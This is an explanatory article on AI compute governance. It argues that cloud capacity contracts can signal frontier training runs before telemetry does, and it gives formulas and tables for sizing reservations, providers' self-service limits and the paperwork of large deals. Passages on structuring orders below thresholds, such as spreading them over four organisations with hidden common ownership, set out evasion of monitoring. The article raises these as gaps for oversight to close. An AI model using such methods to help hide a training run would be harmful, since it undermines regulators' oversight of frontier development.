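# Cloud capacity contracts as early signs of frontier AI training runs

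## Training runs, cloud providers and the case for watching contracts

In a cloud capacity contract, a company that rents out computing hardware guarantees a customer a set number of machines for a set period. Developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on these contracts because training one model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and some of the best-known developers own hardly any chips. Customers sign before the chips start work, so a provider's sales staff may hear about a big training run before its engineers could detect it, as a few AI governance researchers have pointed out since 2023.

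### Training runs and their size

An AI model is a very long list of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly. A frontier training run does this on a large cluster of machines, at or near the largest scale of its time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training from other uses of the same hardware: testing designs beforehand, refining the trained model on a smaller data set afterwards, and running the finished model for users, called inference. A customer who rents ten thousand chips may want them for any of these purposes.

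People in the field measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Grok-3, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10^26. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26. It estimates that the size of frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

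The phrase "knows of" matters because many developers publish too little to work out the size of a run directly. When Epoch AI has to infer it from a model's test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Not every leading model comes from a record-sized run, either. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases much less. A reply to the post narrows the claim to most of the Claude models of 2026, so the largest may have used more. Still, a 2023 US executive order set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting a run, so a very capable model can apparently fall below a threshold meant to catch such models.

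A single chip would take far longer than a human lifetime to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore spread the work over many accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Each computer, or node, holds several accelerators, and a network links the nodes into a cluster. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster and its power and cooling equipment.

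The wiring matters about as much as the number of chips. Each chip works on a slice of the data or the model, and the chips must constantly swap results before any of them can continue, so one slow link can hold up thousands of chips. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same physical place.

Developers can make up for a smaller cluster by running it for longer, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to expect that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of hardware, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, a bigger run will need more chips, which Epoch AI says developers could get by building clusters faster or distributing training over more clusters. Both mean reserving more capacity, but the second might also split one large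 reservation into several smaller ones, possibly with different companies, which would be harder to spot.

### Who rents out accelerators

Three kinds of company stand between the chip maker and the developer. Large general clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, sell all kinds of computing to all kinds of customers. Specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, concentrate on accelerators. Data-centre landlords, such as QTS, Vantage and STACK, supply the building, power and cooling, and their tenants typically install their own machines. A landlord knows how many megawatts its tenant has leased but may have little idea which developer uses them. From here on, "provider" means only a company that rents out accelerators.

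Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure includes Meta, although it mostly uses its chips itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

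Rental arrangements can be complicated. In Epoch AI's records of large sites, CoreWeave owns the Helios data centre and Microsoft, itself one of the biggest providers, uses it. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, built the Colossus 1 cluster, and Anthropic now uses it. For a QTS campus at Cedar Rapids, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2027, the records name neither an owner nor a user. So the company running the machines need not be the one that signed with the developer, and a contract from which an insider could learn a great deal may be one or two steps removed from the hardware.

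Customers can rent machines on demand or reserve them. On demand, they open an account, pick a machine from a web page and pay for as long as it runs, with billing in units that Heim and colleagues say range from seconds to hours. The provider doesn't guarantee that the machine will be available the next day. With a capacity reservation, the customer commits to a period, which Heim and colleagues put at anything from days to months, and the provider sets the machines aside. Customers can make small reservations through a web console, so the term "capacity contract" is better kept for reservations that a customer negotiates individually with the provider's sales staff, since only these involve dealings between people.

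### Telemetry and the know-your-customer duty

Telemetry is the stream of technical measurements that a provider takes of running machines, such as power draw, traffic between nodes and how busy each accelerator is. Providers collect it mainly to keep the hardware healthy, and it does not normally include the customer's code or data. It can help spot large training runs, which draw high power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power readings alone cannot distinguish these workloads. Telemetry also cannot reveal a run before it starts, because idle machines yield no trace of it.

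A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal duty to verify who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. The duty comes from banking. Allison and Triolo (2024) explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that many countries make banks vet their customers and report suspicious transactions to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States, the duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act's 2001 amendments to it. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, writes the standards that member states put into their own law.

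The banking record is mixed. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to do the same with computing, splitting one big project into parts that each stay under the limit.

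Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI computing in 2023, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. Allison and Triolo trace that proposal to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had exploited Microsoft's cloud services while breaking into government networks. The order was a response to hacking, and AI training was added to the rules later.

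KYC is relevant to contracts because a seller checks the buyer before handing anything over. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that, for chip exporters, KYC works well as a screen before a sale but cannot be used to monitor the buyer afterwards. For a cloud provider, the natural time to do the check is while negotiating a capacity contract.

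### The argument from contracts

A frontier training run needs thousands of closely linked accelerators for months. Developers cannot count on finding these on demand, so they reserve them. For a reservation of that size, the developer and the cloud provider have to negotiate which chips, how many, where, from what date and at what price. These negotiations produce quotes, drafts and eventually a signed agreement before the run begins. The provider's commercial staff may therefore know about a run before the provider's engineers have anything to measure.

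The argument goes back to Egan and Heim, who proposed that providers run KYC checks on any customer whose use of computing power passed a threshold, counted in operations. In an appendix, they argue that providers can in practice tell in advance who will cross the threshold, even though operations accumulate only as a customer works, because they already know about large orders. Accelerators were scarce, so anyone who needed thousands had to ask ahead of time. Developers also prefer one large interconnected cluster to smaller amounts of capacity in different data centres, and orders in the "two-digit dollar millions" usually go through a sales team. In the body of the paper, they add that in many cases the contract itself specifies the total amount of computing power.

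Contracts can give early warning of a frontier training run in many cases, but not all. Egan and Heim allow that a customer may buy more over time and gradually cross the threshold, so they propose a running count of chip-hours with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the limit. They expected few such cases, because the gap between ordinary users and frontier developers is so wide that most customers would either start above the line or never come near it. That seems plausible for 2023, but it is based on reasoning about the market, without contract data, and depends partly on a shortage that could end. The preference for a single well-connected cluster and the size of the bill look like more lasting reasons.

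According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Companies negotiate contracts for purchases that large, which strengthens the case for watching contracts. But the scale also makes it harder to link a contract to any one training run. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Egan and Heim described a smaller version of this problem, noting that developing a system may take two to four times the computing power of the training run itself.

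Heim and colleagues ask how a provider might tell what a customer is doing without looking at code or data. The simplest method they offer uses only the type and number of devices a customer requests. In their example, a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network in 2024 is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. Multiplying the speed of the hardware by the time the customer has it gives a compute budget, the most operations the customer could perform and hence an upper limit on any single run.

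They treat this as a reason to look more closely, and go on to finer methods that rely on telemetry. They also present it as a use of billing data, which include hours that accumulate only as the machines run. Under a reservation, however, the provider also knows the hours in advance, so it can work out the compute budget on the day of signing, and possibly from a serious draft. Combining the two papers in this way gives the strongest argument for using contracts as a signal.

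The idea is still more a proposal than a practice. In a 2026 survey of ways to enforce US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald classed audits of the capacity that clouds have provisioned to their customers as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive.

Before providers or regulators rely on contracts, they need to settle whether contracts really give an earlier signal, whether that signal is more reliable than telemetry, and which developers it misses. A customer can sign a deal for several years of capacity so long before a run that the contract is hardly evidence of that run. An order shows what a customer could do with the machines, while telemetry shows something of what the customer is actually doing. Google and Meta train models on fleets that their own companies own, so they don't need contracts with outside providers.

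## How large a reservation a training run needs

A provider can estimate how many accelerators a training run needs with a single division:

accelerators = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds)

The bracket is the work one accelerator does during the whole run, so dividing the size of the run by it gives the number of accelerators. Epoch AI often reverses this calculation, multiplying hardware by training time to estimate the size of a run when the developer reveals both but not the number of operations.

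### Where the numbers come from

The number of operations is the size of the run one is looking for, such as the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Some developers count that step as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, to match the way chip makers quote speeds. Mixing the two conventions makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

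Peak speed is the chip maker's figure for how fast a chip can run. It is higher when the chip stores each number less precisely, in fewer bits. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers on the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. The two chips have the same peak speed, so 10^15 is a good round figure for an H100 doing 16-bit work. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach about 2.5 × 10^15.

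No training run gets near the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of it in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge data set. They chose lower values than Epoch AI usually uses because the H800 has slower memory and slower links than the H100, so 35% is a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster of H100s. This percentage is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, since the provider has to guess it before the run starts.

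The time comes from the contract, unless the term is very long. A customer may reserve chips for three years but is unlikely to spend all three on one model, so the provider can cap the time at about nine months. Longer runs make poor use of hardware (Epoch AI gives a median limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2), largely because the number of operations needed to reach the same result falls to about a third each year. A developer planning a very long run would therefore do better to wait and start a shorter one.

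### A worked example

A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 37,000 accelerators for 90 days, if each has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 35% of that peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each accelerator performs 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or roughly 2.7 × 10^21 operations. Dividing 10^26 by that gives the number of accelerators. The run uses 79 million accelerator-hours, which cost $160 million to $240 million at $2 to $3 an hour. The table changes one assumption at a time.

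| Case | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $2–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, 90 days, 35% of a 10^15 peak | 37,000 | 79 million | $160–240 million |
| 10^25 operations | 3,700 | 7.9 million | $16–24 million |
| 180 days | 18,400 | 79 million | $160–240 million |
| Newer chip, peak 2.5 × 10^15 | 14,700 | 32 million | $130–160 million (at $4–5) |
| 15% of peak achieved | 86,000 | 185 million | $370–560 million |
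| 8-bit numbers, peak 1.5 × 10^15 | 24,500 | 53 million | $110–160 million |

Doubling the length of a training run halves the number of chips it needs but doesn't change the accelerator-hours. A customer can make an order look smaller by spreading it over more time, and a provider that tracks only the number of chips would miss this. Accelerator-hours are the better measure, as long as the provider also adjusts for chip speed.

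A range of $2 to $3 per H100-hour is fair for a large negotiated contract, though by late 2026 the upper end is probably the safer guess because rental prices rose sharply that year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, the run in the first table row would cost about $187 million. Other ways of renting cost more. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, gives a range of $2 to $12 for on-demand rental and a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 per H100-hour for Capacity Blocks, prepaid reservations that need no negotiation, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price, the same run would cost $474 million.

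Newer chips cost more per hour but less per operation. In 2026, the venture investor Tunguz found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $1.80 an hour more than the H200, an improved H100. The $4 to $5 in the table roughly accounts for that gap.

### How big the largest known runs are

The example is well below the current record. The operation counts in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates, except for GPT-6 Astra's. The last column applies the formula, with the example's assumptions, to show the reservation each run would need today. The developers often used different hardware.

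| Model | Operations | Compared with the example | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 times | 7,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 times | 14,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 times | 24,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 times | 55,000 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times | 169,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 times | 184,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9 × 10^26 | 9 times | 331,000 |

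These estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI rates its figures for Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 as high-precision and its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It also has limited data on closed frontier models released since early 2025, so there may be large runs that nobody outside the developer has sized.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes from a New York Times count cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The count rises from 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly an octillion (10^27) for Astra, a fifty-million-fold increase. Multiplying the GPT-1 figure by fifty million gives 9 × 10^26 operations for Astra.

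The hardware OpenAI has described fits this figure fairly well. OpenAI says Astra was its largest run yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). If each chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 35% of that, 100,000 of them would need about 119 days for 9 × 10^26 operations. The run would be shorter if much of the work used 8-bit numbers. OpenAI has not published the duration, but four months is a believable length for a frontier run.

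Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. Under the same assumptions, they could perform 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 27 times as many as in the example.

Astra seems to have run at one site, but Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 each across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A provider that considers the size of each reservation separately could therefore miss a run split across several reservations.

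### Reinforcement learning

The formula treats the whole run as one steady kind of work, which suits pre-training. Developers now follow pre-training with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, which uses the chips less efficiently.

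Chips run further below their peak performance in this stage, but how much further is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, a run that split its 10^26 operations evenly between the two stages would need about 83,000 H100s for 90 days, more than twice as many as the example. Copies of the model can attempt problems independently, so the chips for this stage need not all sit in one tightly wired cluster, and an order for them could look like an order for chips to serve users.

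Reinforcement learning has become a large part of some runs. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more computing on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. A similar shift helps explain why OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI moved its effort to post-training, the stages after pre-training, but did not take the time to scale them up fully because of competition. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more computing than GPT-4.5 did, and Astra used about 14 times as much, based on the figures above.

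The share may not keep rising. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to argue that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He says developers could make increases that large only because they started from a very low base, and that such increases will soon be impractical. If he is right, the low-efficiency part of a run will grow more slowly than it has recently. Until that is clearer, the example's 37,000 is better read as a low estimate for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

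### Most of the capacity goes to other work

Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, use only part of their research computing. The rest goes to experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and to generating training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total for OpenAI in 2024, when its research computing cost about $5 billion. They made up 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The Chinese figures were available because both companies had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their spending.

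The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model. Without that model, the share falls to 12.2%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Even with these caveats, the effect on sizing is large. If a customer reserved the example's 79 million accelerator-hours and divided them as OpenAI divided its research computing in 2024, final runs would get about 7.6 million hours. That is enough for roughly 10^25 operations across all of them, a tenth of what the whole reservation could do. If final runs got the same share as at MiniMax, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25. Some of the capacity may also go to serving users, which would lower these totals further.

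The shares are averages over a year, and a developer can concentrate its capacity when it wants to, so a provider can't simply divide every order by ten. A tenth of a year's accelerator-hours would keep the developer's entire research fleet busy for about five weeks, or half of it for ten weeks. The compute budget still limits the size of a run, but the developer decides how much of that budget to use.

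Elon Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceXAI was training seven models at the same time on its Colossus 2 cluster, including two with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The cluster also supplies computing to Anthropic. Because the cluster is shared, putting its full size into the formula would overestimate the size of any single run.

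### Why the reservation shrinks over time

For a fixed number of operations, the reservation shrinks whenever chips get faster or developers use them more efficiently. Moving from the H100 to Blackwell cuts the reservation in the example from 37,000 chips to 14,700. Raising utilization from 15% to 35% of peak cuts it by more than half. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers removes about another third, though Denain and Wu took only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, to have been trained this way. A rule based on a number of chips will therefore go out of date faster than one based on a number of operations.

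Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability, but not the number of chips needed to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the operations needed fall threefold a year (90% interval 2 to 6). At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations one year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 the next and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. On H100s, the 90-day reservation would fall from 37,000 chips to 12,000 and then 4,100. On Blackwell chips, the last figure would be about 1,600.

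The bill falls even faster, because the computing that a dollar buys also grows about 1.35-fold each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training a model of a given ability to about a quarter each year, so a $200 million reservation becomes a $50 million one a year later. The 2026 rise in rental prices has worked against this, but improvements in training methods have a much larger effect. Because costs fall this way, Egan and Heim wanted governments to reassess any threshold regularly. That would keep the threshold tied to what models can do, but lowering it would also bring in many smaller customers.

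### What counts as large today

An H100 running at its 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations per second would need 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so an order for fewer hours is too small for such a run at that precision. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum drops to about 18 million hours. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, and the example's 79 million hours is a fair central estimate.

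About 40 million H100-hours, half the central estimate, is a sensible threshold for a closer look. A smaller reservation could hold a 10^26 run only if the developer reached more than 70% of peak in 16-bit work, or about 46% in 8-bit work. The 16-bit figure is twice the top of Denain and Wu's range. The threshold equals about 18,500 H100s or 7,400 Blackwell chips for 90 days, or about 6,200 H100s for nine months. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the H100s would cost $80 million to $120 million. Developers now spread runs over several clusters, so providers should add up everything a customer has reserved before comparing it with the threshold.

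It is harder to say whether 10^26 is still the right size to look for. A run that size is now a small expense for the biggest developers. OpenAI's computing budget of about $50 billion for 2026 would pay for 200 to 300 runs like the example, and the example's 37,000 chips are about 2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Someone interested only in runs near today's record would look for orders about nine times larger, around 360 million H100-hours.

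There is also a case for a lower line, because Anthropic says that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. A line for 10^25 would be about 4 million H100-hours, or roughly 1,850 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $8 million to $12 million. But runs of that size are now routine. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 by mid-2025, and the largest data centre at the end of that year could have done more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Many customers would cross the lower line without doing anything unusual. For someone concerned with the frontier, 40 million H100-hours is the better default, with the lower line kept for customers the provider knows little about.

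An estimate of the hours a given run needs can be off by roughly a factor of two either way. A very efficient run of 10^26 operations might take 40 million H100-hours, and one at 15% of peak would take 185 million. The error is much larger when the formula is used in reverse to infer a run from an order, because an order for 79 million hours could cover one run of 10^26 operations, ten smaller runs or no training at all.

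## How large capacity is bought, and what records the sale creates

The argument from contracts holds only if nobody can get enough accelerators for a frontier run without talking to a provider's sales staff. Under the limits that providers publish on what customers can reserve by themselves, this is mostly true for a run of 10^26 operations but not for a run of 10^25. Even at 10^26, there is less room to spare than Egan and Heim's 2023 argument suggests.

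### What customers can reserve by themselves

The table lists the largest reservation that each provider offers or advertises as self-service. The last column multiplies the number of accelerators by the length of the term. For comparison, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 79 million H100-hours, and the threshold for a closer look is 40 million H100-hours.

| Route | Most accelerators | Longest term | How far ahead | Accelerator-hours at the limit |
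|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | 2,048 GPUs per organisation | 182 days | 8 weeks | 8.9 million |
| Google calendar mode | 640 GPUs per request | 90 days | 60 days | 1.4 million |
| Google on-demand reservation | 8,000 H100s per request | No limit | Starts at once | 17 million every 90 days |
| Azure capacity reservation | Excludes the large training machines | No limit | Starts at once | None on those machines |
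| Lambda 1-Click Clusters | 512 GPUs | 1 year | No stated limit | 4.5 million |
| Together AI GPU clusters | Over 4,000 GPUs, as advertised | 180 days | No stated limit | 17 million |

To buy a Capacity Block from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer enters a machine type, a number of machines and a range of dates, and AWS offers a matching block at a price that depends on supply and demand. The customer can't cancel the purchase. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* gives a limit of 64 machines per block, which equals 512 GPUs or 1,024 of Amazon's Trainium chips. An organisation can hold several blocks, but no more than 256 machines on any one date across all its accounts.

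A customer who held 2,048 H100s for the full 182 days could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, assuming 35% of peak speed. The same number of Blackwell chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25, more than GPT-4 took. A developer could therefore book enough capacity through a web page to train a model on GPT-4's scale, if Amazon had the chips free. Networking might be a problem, because Amazon promises to place machines close together only within a block, and 2,048 GPUs would span four blocks. Amazon sells a tool, SageMaker HyperPod flexible training plans, that runs training jobs across several blocks, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*.

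Amazon has also raised the time limit on a block, from 14 days when it launched the product in November 2023 (AWS, 2023) to six months by February 2025. The number of machines per block hasn't changed, but a single block can now provide 13 times as many accelerator-hours, and newer chips do more work in each hour. The gap between self-service and frontier runs is therefore worth rechecking every year or so for anyone who relies on it.

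Google's closest equivalent is calendar mode. Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler finds free capacity, and Google approves a valid request within a minute. Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type* lists a limit per request of 80 GPU machines, normally with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 of Google's own TPU chips. Customers can look up to 60 days ahead for GPUs and 120 for TPUs. Another option, Flex-start, lasts at most seven days and doesn't guarantee capacity, so it is of little use for a long training run.

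Google's on-demand reservations come closest to violating the assumption. A customer can request up to 1,000 machines, starting immediately and with no end date. Google excludes its newer GPU machines from these reservations but not its H100 machines, so one request could cover 8,000 H100s. If the customer kept them for nine months, they would supply 52 million accelerator-hours, above the threshold for a closer look.

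To make such a request, the customer needs enough quota, Google's limit on how much each customer may use, and a request to raise it that far would probably go to a person. The chips also have to be free at that moment. If the customer insists on machines that sit close together, the maximum drops to 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs. Google also offers ordinary future reservations with no stated size limit, but it tells customers to speak to its staff before requesting most GPU machines this way, and warns that it will probably decline the request otherwise. Customers who want a large, tightly connected cluster with a guaranteed date normally go through the account team, which is also the only way to reserve some of the newest machines.

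Azure customers can create a capacity reservation through the web portal and delete it at any time. In early 2025, Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* excluded the ND-series, a family of machines designed for large training jobs that scales to thousands of linked GPUs. The August 2026 edition still excluded the series in Microsoft's China regions. Customers who want those machines guaranteed presumably have to negotiate with Microsoft.

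The word "reservation" on an Azure customer's bill can also mislead, because it may refer to a Reserved Instance, a one-year or three-year billing discount that doesn't guarantee any hardware will be available. *Demystifying On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (KenHooverMSFT, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, makes the same point. It adds that a request for a capacity reservation fails if the region is full, and that a customer's script may have to retry for days or weeks before it succeeds.

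It is harder to tell how the specialist clouds sell large clusters. In 2024, Lambda advertised its clusters with the slogan "Self serve. No human in the loop", on a page titled *On-demand, datacenter-scale AI compute*. Two years later, the company still calls them self-serve and offers 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs, but every row of its price list is labelled "Talk to our team". Its technical guide, *1-Click Clusters*, gives a lower limit of 512 GPUs. Customers fill in a form on the website, Lambda approves the request, and the customer has ten days to pay the invoice. Lambda's staff now seem to be involved in the sale, at least for larger orders.

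Together AI lets customers reserve clusters for 3 to 180 days on its website and refers custom requirements to an account team. In 2025, the company advertised self-serve clusters and reservations of 8 to more than 4,000 GPUs. Reserving 4,000 Blackwell chips for 180 days would provide about 43 million H100-hours, slightly more than the threshold for a closer look. The advertised offer is the best evidence against the assumption because it suggests that a customer could reserve that much without speaking to anyone. But an advertised range is weaker evidence than a published limit, and the company may handle the biggest orders by hand. At Crusoe, another specialist cloud, customers can start some GPU types on demand and need a reservation for others.

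To assemble a training run of 10^26 operations from Amazon's self-service capacity, a customer would need four separate organisations, each holding the maximum number of Blackwell GPUs for six months. The customer would also have to hide the organisations' common ownership and train across clusters that might be poorly connected.

It would also cost much more. Lambda listed H100s at $5.54 an hour in October 2026 for clusters of 256, compared with $2.35 for a one-year contract that March. At those prices, the 79 million hours would cost about $438 million instead of $187 million. A developer therefore has good reason to buy through the sales team, unless it would pay about $250 million more for secrecy.

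### From inquiry to signed contract

Google publishes the steps of a negotiated reservation, and the law firm Mayer Brown has described the paperwork behind larger deals. The table draws on both sources, and on ordinary commercial practice for stages that neither covers, such as credit checks and acceptance tests.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Rough chip type, number and dates, perhaps the purpose | Sales staff | Very loose, since the customer may be asking several providers |
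| Technical sizing | Machine type, exact number, site, network layout, start and end dates | Sales staff and engineers | A draft that either side can drop |
| Credit check | Legal name, owners, finances | Finance and legal staff | Firm about identity, with little about the run |
| Contract and order form | Price, quantity, term, minimum payment, rules on use | Legal staff on both sides | Binding |
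| Deposit | Payer, amount, date | Finance staff and banks | The customer has paid |
| Delivery schedule | Batches of chips, sites, dates | Supply and data-centre staff | Binding, though dates slip |
| Acceptance test | Working chips, measured network speed | Engineers on both sides | The cluster exists |
| Billing | Hours reserved, sometimes hours used | Finance staff | Firm about capacity, often weak about use |
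| Amendment | Added capacity, new dates, new owner | Legal staff | Binding but easy to overlook |

The sizing stage produces the most useful technical record. According to Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer supplies the machine type, zone, number of machines, and start and end times, which are enough to calculate the compute budget. The customer also chooses whether Google performs maintenance on all the machines together or at different times. A developer running one job across the whole cluster would probably prefer simultaneous maintenance, because one missing machine can hold up the rest. This choice is only weak evidence of a single large job, since a customer running several smaller jobs might choose the same.

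Google asks customers what the machines are for only when they reserve the TPU v5e, an older chip, through its self-service calendar mode. They must choose "batch", which Google recommends for training, or "serving", which it recommends for inference, according to Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*. Nobody appears to check the answer, but the menu is evidence that a provider can put the question on an order form without much trouble.

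Once Google has these details, it creates a draft reservation, which the customer reviews and submits. The draft is a database entry with a status label, and a customer can list all its drafts with a single command. Google could presumably list drafts across all customers, which would be much easier than searching the emails of hundreds of salespeople. For monitoring, the draft is the earliest record that is both detailed and easy to search.

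Google approves a draft within minutes of submission, after which the customer can't change the details. The customer can still cancel until Google starts provisioning the machines. After that, it has to pay from the start date whether or not it uses them. A count of approvals would therefore include some orders that customers later cancelled.

The credit check produces much of the information needed for a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A provider that commits thousands of chips to one customer needs to know whether that customer can pay, so its finance staff have a commercial reason to find out who owns the company and where its money comes from. A shell company with no financial statements and no known backers might buy capacity through a web console unnoticed, but it should have a harder time getting credit for a nine-figure order.

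The contract for the largest deals usually consists of several documents. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) advises companies buying an AI firm to obtain every amendment, order form and side letter rather than rely on summaries by the firm's managers. The law firm also warns that a company may have secured computing through a binding letter of intent or a prepayment that doesn't appear on its list of important contracts. A provider's compliance team could likewise miss the documents that give the actual quantities if it searches only signed master agreements.

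### What the contract commits the customer to

A take-or-pay term requires the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Mayer Brown lists such terms among the features of AI computing contracts, along with multi-year commitments, minimum spending and prepayment. Google also charges for unused capacity under its account-team reservations.

Take-or-pay terms make a contract better evidence that the customer wants the capacity, since a customer is unlikely to commit tens of millions of dollars as a bluff. They also make it slightly worse evidence of how the customer will use the capacity. A customer that must pay for the machines even if they sit idle will want to keep them busy, and can run experiments or inference on them if the planned training run is late or cancelled.

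Some contracts also limit what the provider can learn after the sale. Mayer Brown tells buyers to check for restrictions on training data, model weights, logging, prohibited uses of AI and the provider's access to telemetry. A provider that has agreed not to look at detailed usage data may have little evidence besides the contract, so it should check what the contract allows before planning to verify a suspicious order with telemetry.

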